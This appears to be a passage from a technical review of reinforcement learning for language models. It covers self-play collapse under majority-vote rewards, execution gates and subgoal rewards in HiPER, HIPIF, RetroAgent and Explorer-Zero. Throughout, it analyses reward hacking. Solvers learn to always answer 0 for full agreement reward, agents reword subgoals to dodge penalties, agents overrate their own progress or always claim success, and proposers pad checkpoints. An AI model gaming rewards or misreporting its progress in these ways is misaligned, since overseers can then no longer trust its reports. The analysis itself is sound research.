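This is the majority vote that supplies R-Zero's labels. A graded version sets each rollout's reward to the fraction of the other *G* − 1 rollouts that gave the same answer. Neither version uses the correct answer to compute the reward.

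Suppose a program prints Python's `round(54.5)`. Python rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, so the output is 54. But Qwen3-4B-Base tends to round such numbers up to 55. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, found this kind of mistake in 61 per cent of its answers to questions that expose it. A typical group of 16 rollouts might look like this:

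| Answer | Rollouts | Majority reward | Graded reward | Advantage with majority reward | Advantage with reward for the real output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.77 | −0.67 |
| 54 (correct) | 5 | 0 | 0.27 | −1.29 | +1.48 |
| 54.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.67 |

The majority reward makes 55 more likely and 54 less likely. The average reward is 0.63, about twice the accuracy of 0.31. Once all 16 rollouts answer 55, the reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and every advantage is 0.

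### Why agreement settles on the first favourite

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse this process mathematically. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy gives answer *i*. A language model turns a score for each answer, called a logit, into these probabilities. With the graded reward and one standard form of policy gradient, the logit $z_i$ changes at the rate

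$$z_i' = p_i - \sum_j p_j^2$$

The sum is the average agreement between two attempts, so answers with a probability above it become more likely and the rest become less likely. In the rounding example the sum is 0.49, so the answer 55, with a probability of 0.63, becomes more likely, while 54 becomes less likely.

Exploration can slow or stop this concentration. One way to add exploration is to pull the policy towards giving all *n* possible answers equal probability. Hwang and Hwang prove that if the strength of this pull is below 1/*n*, almost every policy concentrates on whichever answer was most likely at the start. If the strength is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), the policy ends up giving every answer the same probability. Between these limits, the result depends on the starting policy. For ten possible answers, the limits are 0.10 and 0.28.

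Neither outcome corrects a wrong majority. Exploration that treats all answers alike can't change which are more common, so 54 can stay among the samples but can't become more common than 55. Hwang and Hwang tested a bonus for rare answers on mathematics problems. With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was correct on 71.0 per cent of problems, up from 56.1 per cent without it, but a single attempt was correct only 36.5 per cent of the time, down from 48.1 per cent.

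The formula describes average behaviour, but real training samples a few answers at a time. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that when two answers start out almost equally likely, chance in the first few groups can let the less likely one win. They kept some models training on multiple-choice questions after one answer had reached a probability of 95 per cent. In 1,792 such cases, no other answer ever became the most likely.

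Both theories assume a fixed set of possible answers, and Hwang and Hwang treat each question separately. A language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so learning an answer to one can change its answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to this coupling between questions.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with the majority reward. By step 846, the model's reasoning reached the correct results for a question about dissolving sugar (68.4 grams) and another about a spinning wheel (a formula for its speed), but its final answer to both was 0. Every rollout answered 0, so the reward was 1.

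### Seven configurations

Pu and colleagues tested three combinations of rewards with the gate and all four without it. Before training, the model's accuracy was 0.14 on the Python tasks and about 0.53 on a test of 150 expressions in the artificial language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Three combinations, including real output for both roles and agreement for both | | 0.67 to 0.71 | About 0.60 |
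| Off | Real output | Real output | Below 0.01 | About 0.53 |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | Below 0.01 | About 0.53 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | Below 0.01 | Below 0.53 |
| Off | Agreement | Agreement | Below 0.01 | 0.18 |

The solver improved greatly on Python when the task filter was on, even if it never received the real output as feedback. Without the filter, it became worse than the untrained model despite being graded against the real output.

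Self-play can collapse in two ways. In the first, the solver's answers agree but are wrong, as in the rounding example. Removing the gate makes this easier because a program that prints a random number has no correct answer. The solver can still earn the full agreement reward by always predicting 0, and it would learn from a pool with many such programs that its answer needn't depend on the program.

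The second route affects solvers that are graded against the real output. Without the gate, the pool fills with ambiguous programs, whose output can change between runs. If a program prints 0 or 1 at random, the solver is right half the time whatever it predicts. The task has an ideal solve rate but teaches nothing, like guessing whether a file has an odd number of characters. Random rewards don't consistently favour wrong answers, so on their own they explain a lack of progress better than a fall from 0.14 to below 0.01. They could still damage the model if the updates accumulate.

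The gated agreement runs may have learned so much without correct answers partly because mistakes on different tasks cancel. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) studied the same base model with groups of 16 on mathematics problems. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The combined update from the whole batch still made the correct answer more likely on 82 per cent of those problems, because the other problems influenced the model far more than each problem's own wrong label did.

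Wilson and colleagues found that this works when the errors are unrelated. In a smaller model from the same family, randomly reversing up to 30 per cent of correct grades preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones destroyed it. Always answering 0 is a shared error of this kind, and a larger batch would not remove it.

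It is unclear how much of this applies to the gated runs. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the shared signal starts to dominate at around 37 to 50 problems per update, and they used 256. Pu and colleagues used only eight tasks per update, so any cancellation would have to build up over many steps.

### Why a truthful proposer made collapse faster

Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the real output than when it used agreement. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

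Their explanation is that a proposer with access to the real output concentrates on clean tasks with definite answers. The solver's attempts can quickly converge on one answer to these tasks, but nothing in the solver's reward steers them towards the correct one. A proposer without this access produces messier tasks, on which the solver's answers vary more and the most common answer may change from one group of attempts to the next. This slows convergence on a single answer.

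For example, 10 of 16 attempts at a clean program might give the same wrong answer, so training reinforces it strongly. On a confusing program, the most common answer might come from only three attempts, and a different answer could be the most common next time. The confusing program is a worse test of skill, but training on it also does less to reinforce any single mistake.

Access to Python therefore helped the proposer find well-formed tasks, but it didn't correct the solver, which earned full reward for repeating an error on them. In the artificial language, the solver's accuracy fell to 0.18 even though neither reward used the real output, so rewarding the proposer based on real output can speed up collapse but isn't necessary for it.

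### Letting a few failed programs through

A real filter might work most of the time but not always. To simulate this, Pu and colleagues gave each program that failed the gate a probability ε, called the leak rate, of being admitted anyway. Valid programs always passed.

At a leak rate of 5 per cent, the gap between the solver's agreement on its training tasks and its true accuracy on them rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test programs of the same kind hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 per cent, but only 0.004 at 40 per cent.

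The failure took longer to show up on a broader test that included easier and unrelated questions. At a leak rate of 40 per cent, the model scored 0.329 on this test, slightly up from 0.313 before training. At 70 per cent, it scored 0.305, just below a starting score of 0.316. A developer who watched only the broad test would have missed a near-total loss of the skill the self-play was supposed to teach.

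A leak rate of 5 per cent also doesn't mean that 5 per cent of the pool is invalid. If a share *f* of proposals fails and the same proportion of valid and leaked programs then reaches the pool, the invalid share is

$$\frac{\varepsilon f}{\varepsilon f + (1-f)}$$

If half of all proposals fail and the gate lets through 5 per cent of those failures, 4.8 per cent of the pool is invalid. That share rises to 31 per cent if nine in ten proposals fail. A proposer that learns to write more failing programs can therefore make more of the pool invalid even if the gate does not change.

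This feedback also limits what theory can predict. Pu and colleagues compare their results with a theory of noisy grading on fixed tasks, in which training becomes harmful when the gate is less likely to admit a valid program than an invalid one. Here the gate's chance of admitting a valid program exceeds its chance of admitting an invalid one by 1 − ε, which was still 0.6 at the leak rate where accuracy fell to 0.004.

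A strict gate leaves training short of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of proposals entered the pool. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Letting in more invalid programs didn't help, because the shortage came mainly from the requirement that tasks match the solver's ability. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

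Another run used a strict gate for 150 steps, then a 5 per cent leak. Its accuracy matched that of the fully gated run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the fully gated run. Oddly, this is also much worse than the run that had the same leak from the start. A late leak might do more harm, or results might vary a lot between runs. The published settings list only one random seed for the leak, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

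### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate prevents collapse under every reward they tested, and that none of those rewards prevents it without the gate. The second conclusion holds for their Python experiment but not for the artificial language, where both solvers graded against the real output stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate. They avoided collapse because every expression in that language already has exactly one answer, which the gate has to ensure in Python.

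A more accurate conclusion is that a task needs a definite answer before any reward can teach the solver to find it. Either the gate or the task language can ensure that it has one. When the language does, the solver's reward determines whether it improves, since the two solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse.

Pu and colleagues consider the gate redundant for truth-graded solvers in the artificial language. But the gated runs reached about 0.60, while these solvers stayed at about 0.53. With only 150 test expressions per run, this difference could be due to chance, but the gate may also have helped them learn.

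A gate may not always prevent collapse. Under agreement training, the 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer 0 to science questions, even though they had definite answers, as gated tasks do. That model had reached step 846, whereas Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps. It also practised on existing questions instead of writing new ones, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, the gated agreement runs show only that one 4-billion-parameter base model didn't collapse on two kinds of short prediction task within 700 steps.

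### What a gate can do for milestones

Part of this result applies directly to agents that set milestones. Suppose a coding agent sets the milestone "write a test that reproduces the bug", and the test passes or fails at random because it depends on timing. Rewarding the agent for reaching this milestone adds noise, as an ambiguous program does. Running the test several times before accepting the milestone would catch many of these cases.

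Recent self-play methods use broader filters. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model prepares for one hard programming problem by writing and solving related ones. The filter rejects programs that crash, run too long or give the same output for every input, and the proposer is penalized for each rejection. The solver earns reward only by passing tests whose answers come from running a reference program. The share of correct attempts rose by 35 percentage points without any check on the target problem itself. *Explorer-Zero* filters agent tasks that have checkpoints. It rejects tasks with redundant subtasks or with instructions that mention objects the proposer never encountered.

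Pu and colleagues' experiment offers only an analogy for judging whether a milestone is useful, because its tasks were complete exercises rather than steps towards a larger goal. A milestone such as "open the file" would pass an execution gate every time, whether or not it helped reach the larger goal. *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair* describes this limit in a model that wrote bugs and learned to fix them, with unit tests as the only check. The bugs drifted away from those programmers encounter, and the model got better at repairing its own bugs but worse at repairing real ones. The remedy was to use a small set of real bugs to guide the bug writer and give the fixer extra training.

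Running a program also doesn't show whether it does what its author intended. Chauhan and colleagues trained a model to misread "at most *n*" as "less than *n*", then had it write task descriptions and programs to compute the answers. On all 1,302 tasks they audited, running the model's program reproduced the mistake. After three rounds of training on these answers, the model was right at most 3 per cent of the time on questions that exposed the misreading. The figure rose to between 23 and 58 per cent when the programs were written by the version of the model from before the mistake was introduced, but a developer who doesn't know which mistakes a model makes has no such version to use. A coding agent that misunderstands a bug could likewise write a test that gives the same result every time but checks the wrong thing.

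Many milestones, such as "identify the likely cause", can't be executed, so the gate would need a judge. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) examines a platform where a language model scored the diversity of training data before deciding whether to admit it. In 9 of 37 configurations, all using the smallest of three judges, the judge gave the same score to data sets with four different levels of imbalance, and nothing signalled an error. The paper recommends removing the property that a gate is supposed to measure and checking that the score changes. For a milestone gate, a developer could submit "open the file" as the milestone for a series of hard bugs and see whether the gate ever rejects it.

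## HiPER, HIPIF and RetroAgent: subgoals an agent names while it works

In self-play, a model writes complete tasks to train on. An agent can also set milestones within a task someone else chose, by naming subgoals as it works. Three methods from 2026 train language-model agents to do this or something close to it. HiPER rewards success at the task and applies small penalties. HIPIF also subtracts reward for subgoals and actions that the environment shows to be mistakes. RetroAgent adds reward based on the agent's own estimate of its progress, so it is the most exposed of the three to lenient grading.

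### HiPER: keep the subgoal or switch

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has one language model write the word KEEP or SWITCH, the current subgoal, and an action at every turn. The model copies the old subgoal after KEEP and writes a new one after SWITCH. If the task is to put a clean cup in the cabinet, the agent might pursue "find a cup" for three turns and then switch to "wash the cup".

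The agent can switch subgoals without any check that it has reached the current one, and reaching one earns no reward. The agent earns 10 for succeeding at the task, and loses 0.1 for each badly formatted turn and a small amount for each KEEP. It therefore gains nothing by naming "look around the room" as a subgoal and then doing it. Hierarchical Actor-Critic likewise rewards its upper level only for reaching the final goal.

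With one reward at the end, training still has to work out which subgoals and actions helped. HiPER does this with Hierarchical Advantage Estimation. It uses a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. The critic makes two predictions: $V^{\mathrm{high}}(s)$ for an agent about to choose a new subgoal in state *s*, and $V^{\mathrm{low}}(s, o)$ for an agent continuing with subgoal *o*. The calculation has four steps:

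1. The SWITCH decisions divide the episode into segments. Segment *k* starts at turn $b_k$, and the agent pursues the same subgoal, $o_k$, throughout.
2. For each subgoal, the method compares the critic's predictions at the start and end of the segment:

$$\delta_k^{\mathrm{high}} = \tilde r_k + \gamma^{\,b_{k+1}-b_k}\, V^{\mathrm{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}}) - V^{\mathrm{high}}(s_{b_k})$$

Here $\tilde r_k$ is the reward received during the segment, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The subgoal's advantage is this difference plus the differences for later segments, each given less weight than the one before.

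3. For each action, the method makes a similar comparison from one turn to the next, using $V^{\mathrm{low}}$. At the last turn of a segment it uses $V^{\mathrm{high}}$ for the next state, so an action also earns credit for leaving the agent well placed to start its next subgoal.
4. For each KEEP or SWITCH, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t^{\mathrm{switch}} = (q_t - \beta_t)\left(V^{\mathrm{high}}(s_t) - V^{\mathrm{low}}(s_t, o_{t-1})\right)$$

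   where $q_t$ is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and $\beta_t$ is the policy's probability of switching. Switching becomes more likely if the critic expects more reward from a new subgoal than from the old one.

Suppose there is no discounting and no penalty, and the critic predicts a reward of 4 at the start of the chore and 6 once the agent is holding a cup. Then "find a cup" gets a difference of 0 + 6 − 4 = 2, although the environment has given no reward yet. "Look around the room" leaves the prediction at 4 and gets 0. If the critic is accurate, the differences for later segments average zero, so an easy subgoal that brings the agent no closer to finishing has no advantage on average, though it can still get credit in a single lucky episode.

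Peng and colleagues prove that the method estimates the policy gradient without bias if the critic is exact and later segments count in full. Under those conditions, the advantages for actions also vary no more than they would without segments. A trained critic only approximates an exact one.

With Qwen2.5-7B, HiPER succeeded on 97.4 per cent of ALFWorld chores and 83.3 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.8 and 75.2 per cent for the best earlier method, GiGPO. On chores involving two objects, success rose from 79.2 to 95.5 per cent.

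A comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter model separates the effect of naming subgoals from the effect of the new advantage estimates. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that also uses a critic, reached 68.2 per cent on ALFWorld. Adding only the KEEP or SWITCH format raised this to 81.3 per cent, and the complete method reached 95.3 per cent. Naming subgoals helped PPO even though the subgoals earned no reward, but adding the format to GRPO lowered its score from 71.1 to 69.8 per cent.

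### Subgoals that last one turn

The penalty for KEEP discourages the agent from holding one subgoal for a whole episode. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, success was 76.6 per cent without the penalty, 95.3 per cent with a penalty of 0.3 per turn, and 91.8 per cent with 0.5.

But an agent can avoid this penalty by rewording its subgoal every turn, without getting better at chores. If it kept one subgoal for a 50-turn episode, its penalties would total 49 × 0.3 = 14.7 before discounting, more than the reward for success. Peng and colleagues report that agents switched subgoals more often early in training, then settled into keeping them for several turns.

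*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports less stable behaviour in smaller models trained using HiPER with the KEEP penalty set to zero. By the end of training, the 0.6-billion-parameter agents were replacing a subgoal only one turn old on more than half of all turns. A subgoal that short is little more than a note about the next action. The agents also made the opposite mistake, keeping a subgoal that had already lasted at least eight turns, on 11 to 15 per cent of turns.

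The milestones often became trivial even though the agent earned nothing for reaching them. Removing the reward for easy subgoals doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to set useful ones. The advantage for switching compares predicted rewards, regardless of how long a subgoal has lasted. If the subgoal's wording hardly affects the agent's actions, the two predictions will be close and the agent will have little reason to keep that subgoal.

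The proposed fix, STAC, subtracts 0.1 from the advantage of a SWITCH that replaces a one-turn subgoal or a KEEP that extends a subgoal of eight turns or more. It leaves the task reward and the advantages for subgoals and actions unchanged. The researchers based the limit of eight on solved ALFWorld chores, which average 5.6 subgoals and so would allow about nine turns for each in a 50-turn episode.

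| | ALFWorld, HiPER | ALFWorld, STAC | WebShop, HiPER | WebShop, STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that replace a one-turn subgoal | 55.3% | 7.3% | 59.7% | 15.1% |
| Turns that keep a subgoal too long | 14.7% | 9.8% | 11.0% | 3.9% |
| Success, Qwen3-0.6B | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Success, Llama-3.2-1B | 28.6% | 52.1% | 1.8% | 17.6% |

The success rates average three runs, each measured at its best point in training. For Qwen on ALFWorld, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 0.2 to 16.0 points. One HiPER run ended with only 1.6 per cent of its turns in a valid format, so part of the gain may come from valid formatting rather than better subgoals. As Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison doesn't show that STAC beats a well-tuned HiPER, because the HiPER runs had no KEEP penalty, which had made a large difference in Peng and colleagues'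 tests.

Longer-lasting subgoals aren't always better. When the researchers raised STAC's penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, agents replaced one-turn subgoals on only 2.2 per cent of turns, but success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4 to 87.5 per cent. The penalty also doesn't depend on a subgoal's content, so an agent could keep "make progress" for seven turns without being penalised.

### HIPIF: rules that only subtract

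The rules in *HIPIF* do examine the content of a subgoal. Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026) train an agent that names a subgoal and judges after every action whether the subgoal is complete. Once the agent judges it complete, the method shortens the subgoal's history to its name and the last observation, and the agent names the next subgoal. The agent receives no reward for judging a subgoal complete.

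The method subtracts reward in four cases:

- The subgoal names an object or container that is absent from the environment.
- The subgoal ends with a failed action, to which the simulator replies "Nothing happens". This rule applies only to episodes that complete the task.
- The agent repeats an action under the same subgoal and gets the same observation.
- The output doesn't follow the required format.

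The score for step *t* is

$$S_t = R_{\mathrm{env}} + r_t^{\mathrm{proc}}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{env}}$ is the reward for the task and $r_t^{\mathrm{proc}}$ is zero or negative. As in GRPO, training then compares these scores within a group of rollouts for the same task.

Because the rules only subtract, no step can score more than the task reward. If success is worth 10, each step of a successful episode scores at most 10, whether the agent names three subgoals or twenty. Naming extra easy subgoals adds nothing to the score, whereas a bonus for each completed subgoal would reward it. The rules are also fixed and base penalties on the environment's responses, so the agent can't avoid a penalty by declaring a subgoal complete.

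Penalties can still reinforce behaviour that achieves nothing, because the method compares scores within a group. Suppose a group has four steps from failed episodes, three scoring 0 and one scoring −0.1 because of a penalty. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the three unpenalised steps get an advantage of +0.58 and the penalised one gets −1.73. Training then makes the unpenalised steps more likely, even though their episodes failed. A penalty of 0.01 would give almost the same advantages, since the division cancels its size. This matters less once some episodes succeed, because the difference between success and failure is then much larger than the penalties.

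The rules also have gaps that an agent could learn to exploit. The subgoal "keep looking" can't break the rule against naming missing objects, because it mentions no object. "Walk to the counter" may be unnecessary, but it breaks no rule if there is a counter. An agent could also escape the penalty for repetition by renaming its subgoal between attempts, because the rule only counts repeats under the same subgoal.

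Diao and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, on VirtualHome, another household simulator, and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. They also removed parts of it in turn. These are the success rates with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Version | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.1% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| No penalties | 90.3% | 57.9% | 57.0% |
| No reflection before each decision | 87.8% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
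| No subgoals or shortened history | 73.9% | 46.9% | 43.1% |

The penalties helped, but subgoals with shortened histories helped most. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 99.2 per cent on ALFWorld. The penalties also reduced the average length of an ALFWorld episode from 20.7 to 16.5 steps, so they didn't lead the agent to add unnecessary actions. However, naming a needless subgoal takes no extra steps, so it wouldn't affect this figure.

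The agent has little to gain from a lenient verdict on its subgoals, because only the task earns reward and an agent that moves on too early loses that reward. In one chore, it had to put two rolls of toilet paper in the toilet. The version without reflection placed the first roll and then named the subgoal "put the second toiletpaper in the toilet", although it hadn't found a second roll. The simulator returned "Nothing happens", and the episode failed. The full version first set out to find the second roll, checked the countertop and then saw one on the holder.

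These results don't show whether HIPIF is better than HiPER. HiPER reached 88.3 per cent on ALFWorld in Diao and colleagues' tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, but Peng and colleagues reported 95.3 per cent for it with a model half that size. Differences in set-up evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

### RetroAgent: a score for the agent's own progress

*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the agent's own assessment of its progress as reward. After each episode, the agent rereads its record and writes a score φ between 0 and 1 for the share of subtasks it completed. It also judges whether it succeeded and writes a lesson, which goes into a memory that the agent uses in half of its later attempts.

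The extra reward for an attempt τ at task *x* is

$$R^{\mathrm{int}}(\tau) = \max\left(0,\; \varphi - \Phi_x\right)$$

where $\Phi_x$ is the highest success rate that any earlier group of attempts at the same task achieved. Suppose the best group so far solved the chore in two of eight attempts, so $\Phi_x$ is 0.25. An attempt that fails but gives itself 0.6 earns 0.35. After a group solves it in six of eight attempts, the same score earns nothing.

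The environment determines the baseline $\Phi_x$, so the agent can't change it by grading itself differently. The maximum self-scored reward also shrinks as the agent masters a task. But if the agent never solves a task, the baseline stays at zero, and the agent can earn reward for the same partial progress, or the same overestimate, in every round. GRPO cancels this reward only when all attempts in the group get the same score.

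RetroAgent checks the agent's verdict against the real outcome, but not its score. In one version, the prompt tells the agent whether it succeeded and shows it an earlier attempt with the opposite result. In the other, the agent has to work out whether it succeeded, and training rewards its reflection by

$$R^{\mathrm{reflect}} = R^{\mathrm{ext}} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{verdict matches outcome}\}$$

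where $R^{\mathrm{ext}}$ is the task reward and the second factor is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. An agent can correctly report failure and still claim to have completed 90 per cent of the subtasks.

The formula also gives no reward for recognising a failure if failed attempts have a task reward of 0, so an agent that always predicts success collects all the available reward. Training applies this reward to the whole reflection, including φ, so high scores written after successful attempts become more likely. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained agent's reflections became more accurate after an early dip. If that accuracy refers to the verdicts, an agent that always predicted success would also become more accurate as it succeeded more often.

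The self-scored reward trains the agent's actions but not the text of its reflection, so the agent gets no direct reward for writing a higher score. It can still learn actions that it overrates in its reflection, just as Zhou's policies learned actions that a frozen judge overrated.

The WebShop ablations, run three times each with Qwen2.5-7B, show how much the self-score adds. In this table, "discounting" means computing advantages from discounted rewards.

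| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO with discounting | 74.7% |
| The same, with a bonus based on real success | 75.0% |
| The same, with a bonus based on the agent's score | 79.7% |
| Full method, agent told the outcome | 78.9% |
| Full method, agent trained to judge the outcome | 82.3% |

The agent's score added 5.0 points, while a bonus calculated from real success added only 0.3, so the score evidently contains useful information about partial progress. Discounting added more, at 7.8 points. The standard deviations between runs were about 3 points.

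Without training for the reflection, the last version's success rate also fell, from 82.3 to 75.8 per cent. But a more accurate reflection doesn't guarantee a more useful reward. When the researchers let the last version compare each attempt with an earlier one, its reflections became the most accurate of all the versions, yet its success rate fell to 77.1 per cent.

The discounting may also encourage needless steps, even if the agent scores itself accurately. The published formula assigns the episode's reward to every step and adds up the discounted amounts, so a longer successful attempt gets a larger total. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, success in ten steps would be worth 8.0 times the reward and success in five steps 4.5 times.

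RetroAgent also succeeded more often than GRPO, with 95.6 versus 77.3 per cent on ALFWorld and 38.3 versus 11.2 per cent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The environment decides success in both, so these gains can't come from lenient grading. In the earlier WebShop experiment, by contrast, rewarding self-ratings from the start lowered success. One possible reason for the difference is that RetroAgent compares a single score per episode with a baseline instead of rewarding every step.

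Success rates don't show whether the agent's scores are accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with GPT-4o's estimates and found closer agreement when the agent could see a contrasting attempt, but those estimates also come from a model. In ALFWorld, a detector like BEACON's could count the milestones the agent reached and show whether the agent's scores for failed attempts drift upwards.

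### One chore under three rewards

Suppose an agent has seven turns to put a clean cup in the cabinet, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. HiPER's KEEP penalty is 0.3, RetroAgent's baseline is 0.25, and each HIPIF penalty is 0.1, which is a made-up value. The table leaves out discounting and RetroAgent's repetition of the reward at every step.

| Episode | HiPER, whole episode | HIPIF, each step | RetroAgent, whole episode |
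|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with three subgoals: find, wash and store the cup | 8.8 | 10 | 10.75 |
| Takes the same actions but names a new subgoal every turn | 10 | 10 | 10.75 |
| Succeeds, but the first of three subgoals is to find a teapot that isn't there | 8.8 | 9.9 where it names the teapot, otherwise 10 | 10.75 |
| Stores a dirty cup, with three subgoals, and scores itself 0.67 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.42 |
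| Stores a dirty cup in the same way but scores itself 1.0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.75 |

HiPER gives 1.2 more reward to the agent that names a new subgoal every turn, because that agent never incurs the penalty for KEEP. HIPIF treats the two successful episodes alike and penalises only the missing teapot. RetroAgent doesn't use subgoals named during the episode, but it gives more reward for the dirty cup when the agent overrates its work.

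These differences are small compared with a reward of 10. But when every attempt at a chore fails, they are the only differences in reward between the attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation makes even small ones matter. An agent's subgoals and self-scores therefore have the most influence on the tasks it can't yet do.

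## Explorer-Zero: the proposer reaches each checkpoint first

*Explorer-Zero*, a 2026 method from researchers at ETH Zurich and Qualcomm AI Research, rewards one model for reaching milestones that another model chose. A proposer carries out a task it invented and saves the state of the environment at each milestone, or checkpoint. A separately trained solver then attempts the task and earns partial reward for reaching the same states. This differs from HiPER and HIPIF, which don't reward an agent for reaching the subgoals it names.

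The solver can't change the checkpoints or the comparison with the saved states, so it can't make its milestones easier or grade itself leniently. The proposer can still save trivial checkpoints, and its reward encourages this.

### From exploration to a checklist

The method needs a program to be able to reset the environment and record its state. The researchers used ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and AppWorld. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as Spotify and Amazon. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having nine apps, 457 functions and about 100 simulated users. The agent writes Python code to operate the apps, and hidden tests check the final state.

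A task comes about as follows:

1. The proposer starts in a state $s_0$ with no task and looks around. In AppWorld, it might log in to Spotify and list the user's playlists.
2. It declares a task that it intends to carry out, which ends the exploration.
3. It carries out the task. Whenever it finishes a meaningful part, it can describe that part, and the system saves what has changed since $s_0$.
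4. It writes the final task description, and the system saves the final state.
5. The environment returns to $s_0$, and the solver attempts the task. It sees the description and the environment's interface, but not the checkpoints or the proposer's actions.

The system compares the changes that the solver and the proposer made to $s_0$. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, any apple can stand in for any other. In AppWorld, the comparison covers only apps that the proposer changed and the task mentions. If a checkpoint involves looking up information, such as an address, the solver must make the same call as the proposer and get the same value. The solver can reach the checkpoints in any order, and each one counts even if the solver later undoes it.

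Like Alice in asymmetric self-play, the proposer proves that a goal is reachable by reaching it. But this proves only that the saved state is reachable, and the solver works from a written description that may be incomplete. Suppose the proposer creates a to-do item with medium priority and leaves the priority out of the description. A solver that chooses low priority has followed the instruction but fails the comparison with the saved state. The filter rejects descriptions that mention things the proposer never encountered, but not descriptions that omit a change it made.

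### The two rewards

The proposer and solver start from the same model and take turns training, with one frozen while the other trains. In AppWorld, training has four cycles, each with 15 proposer updates and 50 solver updates.

An invalid proposal earns nothing. With the published weights, a valid one earns

$$R_{\text{proposer}} = \left(1 - |2\hat p - 1|\right) + 0.3K + 0.3D$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of eight solver attempts that reach the final state, *K* is the number of checkpoints and *D* is the number of different types of action the proposer used. In AppWorld, *D* counts apps. In the other environments, it counts commands such as "open" and "heat". The first term has the same form as R-Zero's reward, but $\hat p$ measures success instead of agreement among answers.

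Some possible proposals that use one app would earn the following.

| Proposal | Solve rate | Checkpoints | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal difficulty | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| The same task with checkpoints | 0.5 | 3 | 2.2 |
| A task the solver always completes | 1.0 | 4 | 1.5 |

The difficulty term is at most 1, while four checkpoints earn 1.2, so a task that teaches the solver nothing about finishing can earn more than a task of ideal difficulty. Adding checkpoints doesn't change the solve rate $\hat p$, which depends only on the final state.

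If the solver reaches *m* of the *K* checkpoints, it earns

$$R_{\text{solver}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it reaches the final state} \\ m/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With no checkpoints, a failed attempt earns 0.

### Learning from groups in which every attempt fails

Partial rewards matter most for tasks that the solver rarely completes, where GRPO groups often have identical rewards and give no signal. *Explorer-Zero* calls this reward collapse. If rewards are only 1 or 0 and each of *G* independent rollouts succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of collapse is

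$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts and a success probability of 0.1, all eight have the same outcome in about 43 per cent of groups, and that outcome is almost always failure.

When there are checkpoints, a group of failed rollouts collapses only if they all reach the same number of checkpoints. If $q_j$ is the probability that a failed rollout reaches exactly *j* of them, this happens with probability

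$$\sum_{j=0}^{K} q_j^{\,G}$$

Suppose failed rollouts reach 0, 1 or 2 checkpoints with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The formula gives 0.6⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.1⁸, or about 1.7 per cent. Every rollout fails in 43 per cent of groups, so the share of all groups that collapse drops from 43 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

Larger groups also make collapse less likely, but the number of rollouts needed rises quickly as tasks get harder. At a success probability of 0.01, about 85 per cent of groups collapse with the 16 rollouts that *Explorer-Zero* uses, and 53 per cent collapse with 64. Reducing this to below 5 per cent takes at least 299 rollouts per group. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists other remedies, such as filtering out these groups, calculating advantages from failed responses, or revising failed responses using reference answers.

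The collapse formula depends only on whether rewards differ, so it also improves when the checkpoints are useless, as long as some failed rollouts reach more of them than others. The researchers' measurements have a similar problem. Near the end of AppWorld training, about 22 per cent of solver rollouts earned no reward, compared with 39 per cent in a version without checkpoints. Rewarding a trivial first step would also lower the share of rollouts that earn nothing. The two versions also trained on different tasks.

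### A failed attempt can earn the full reward

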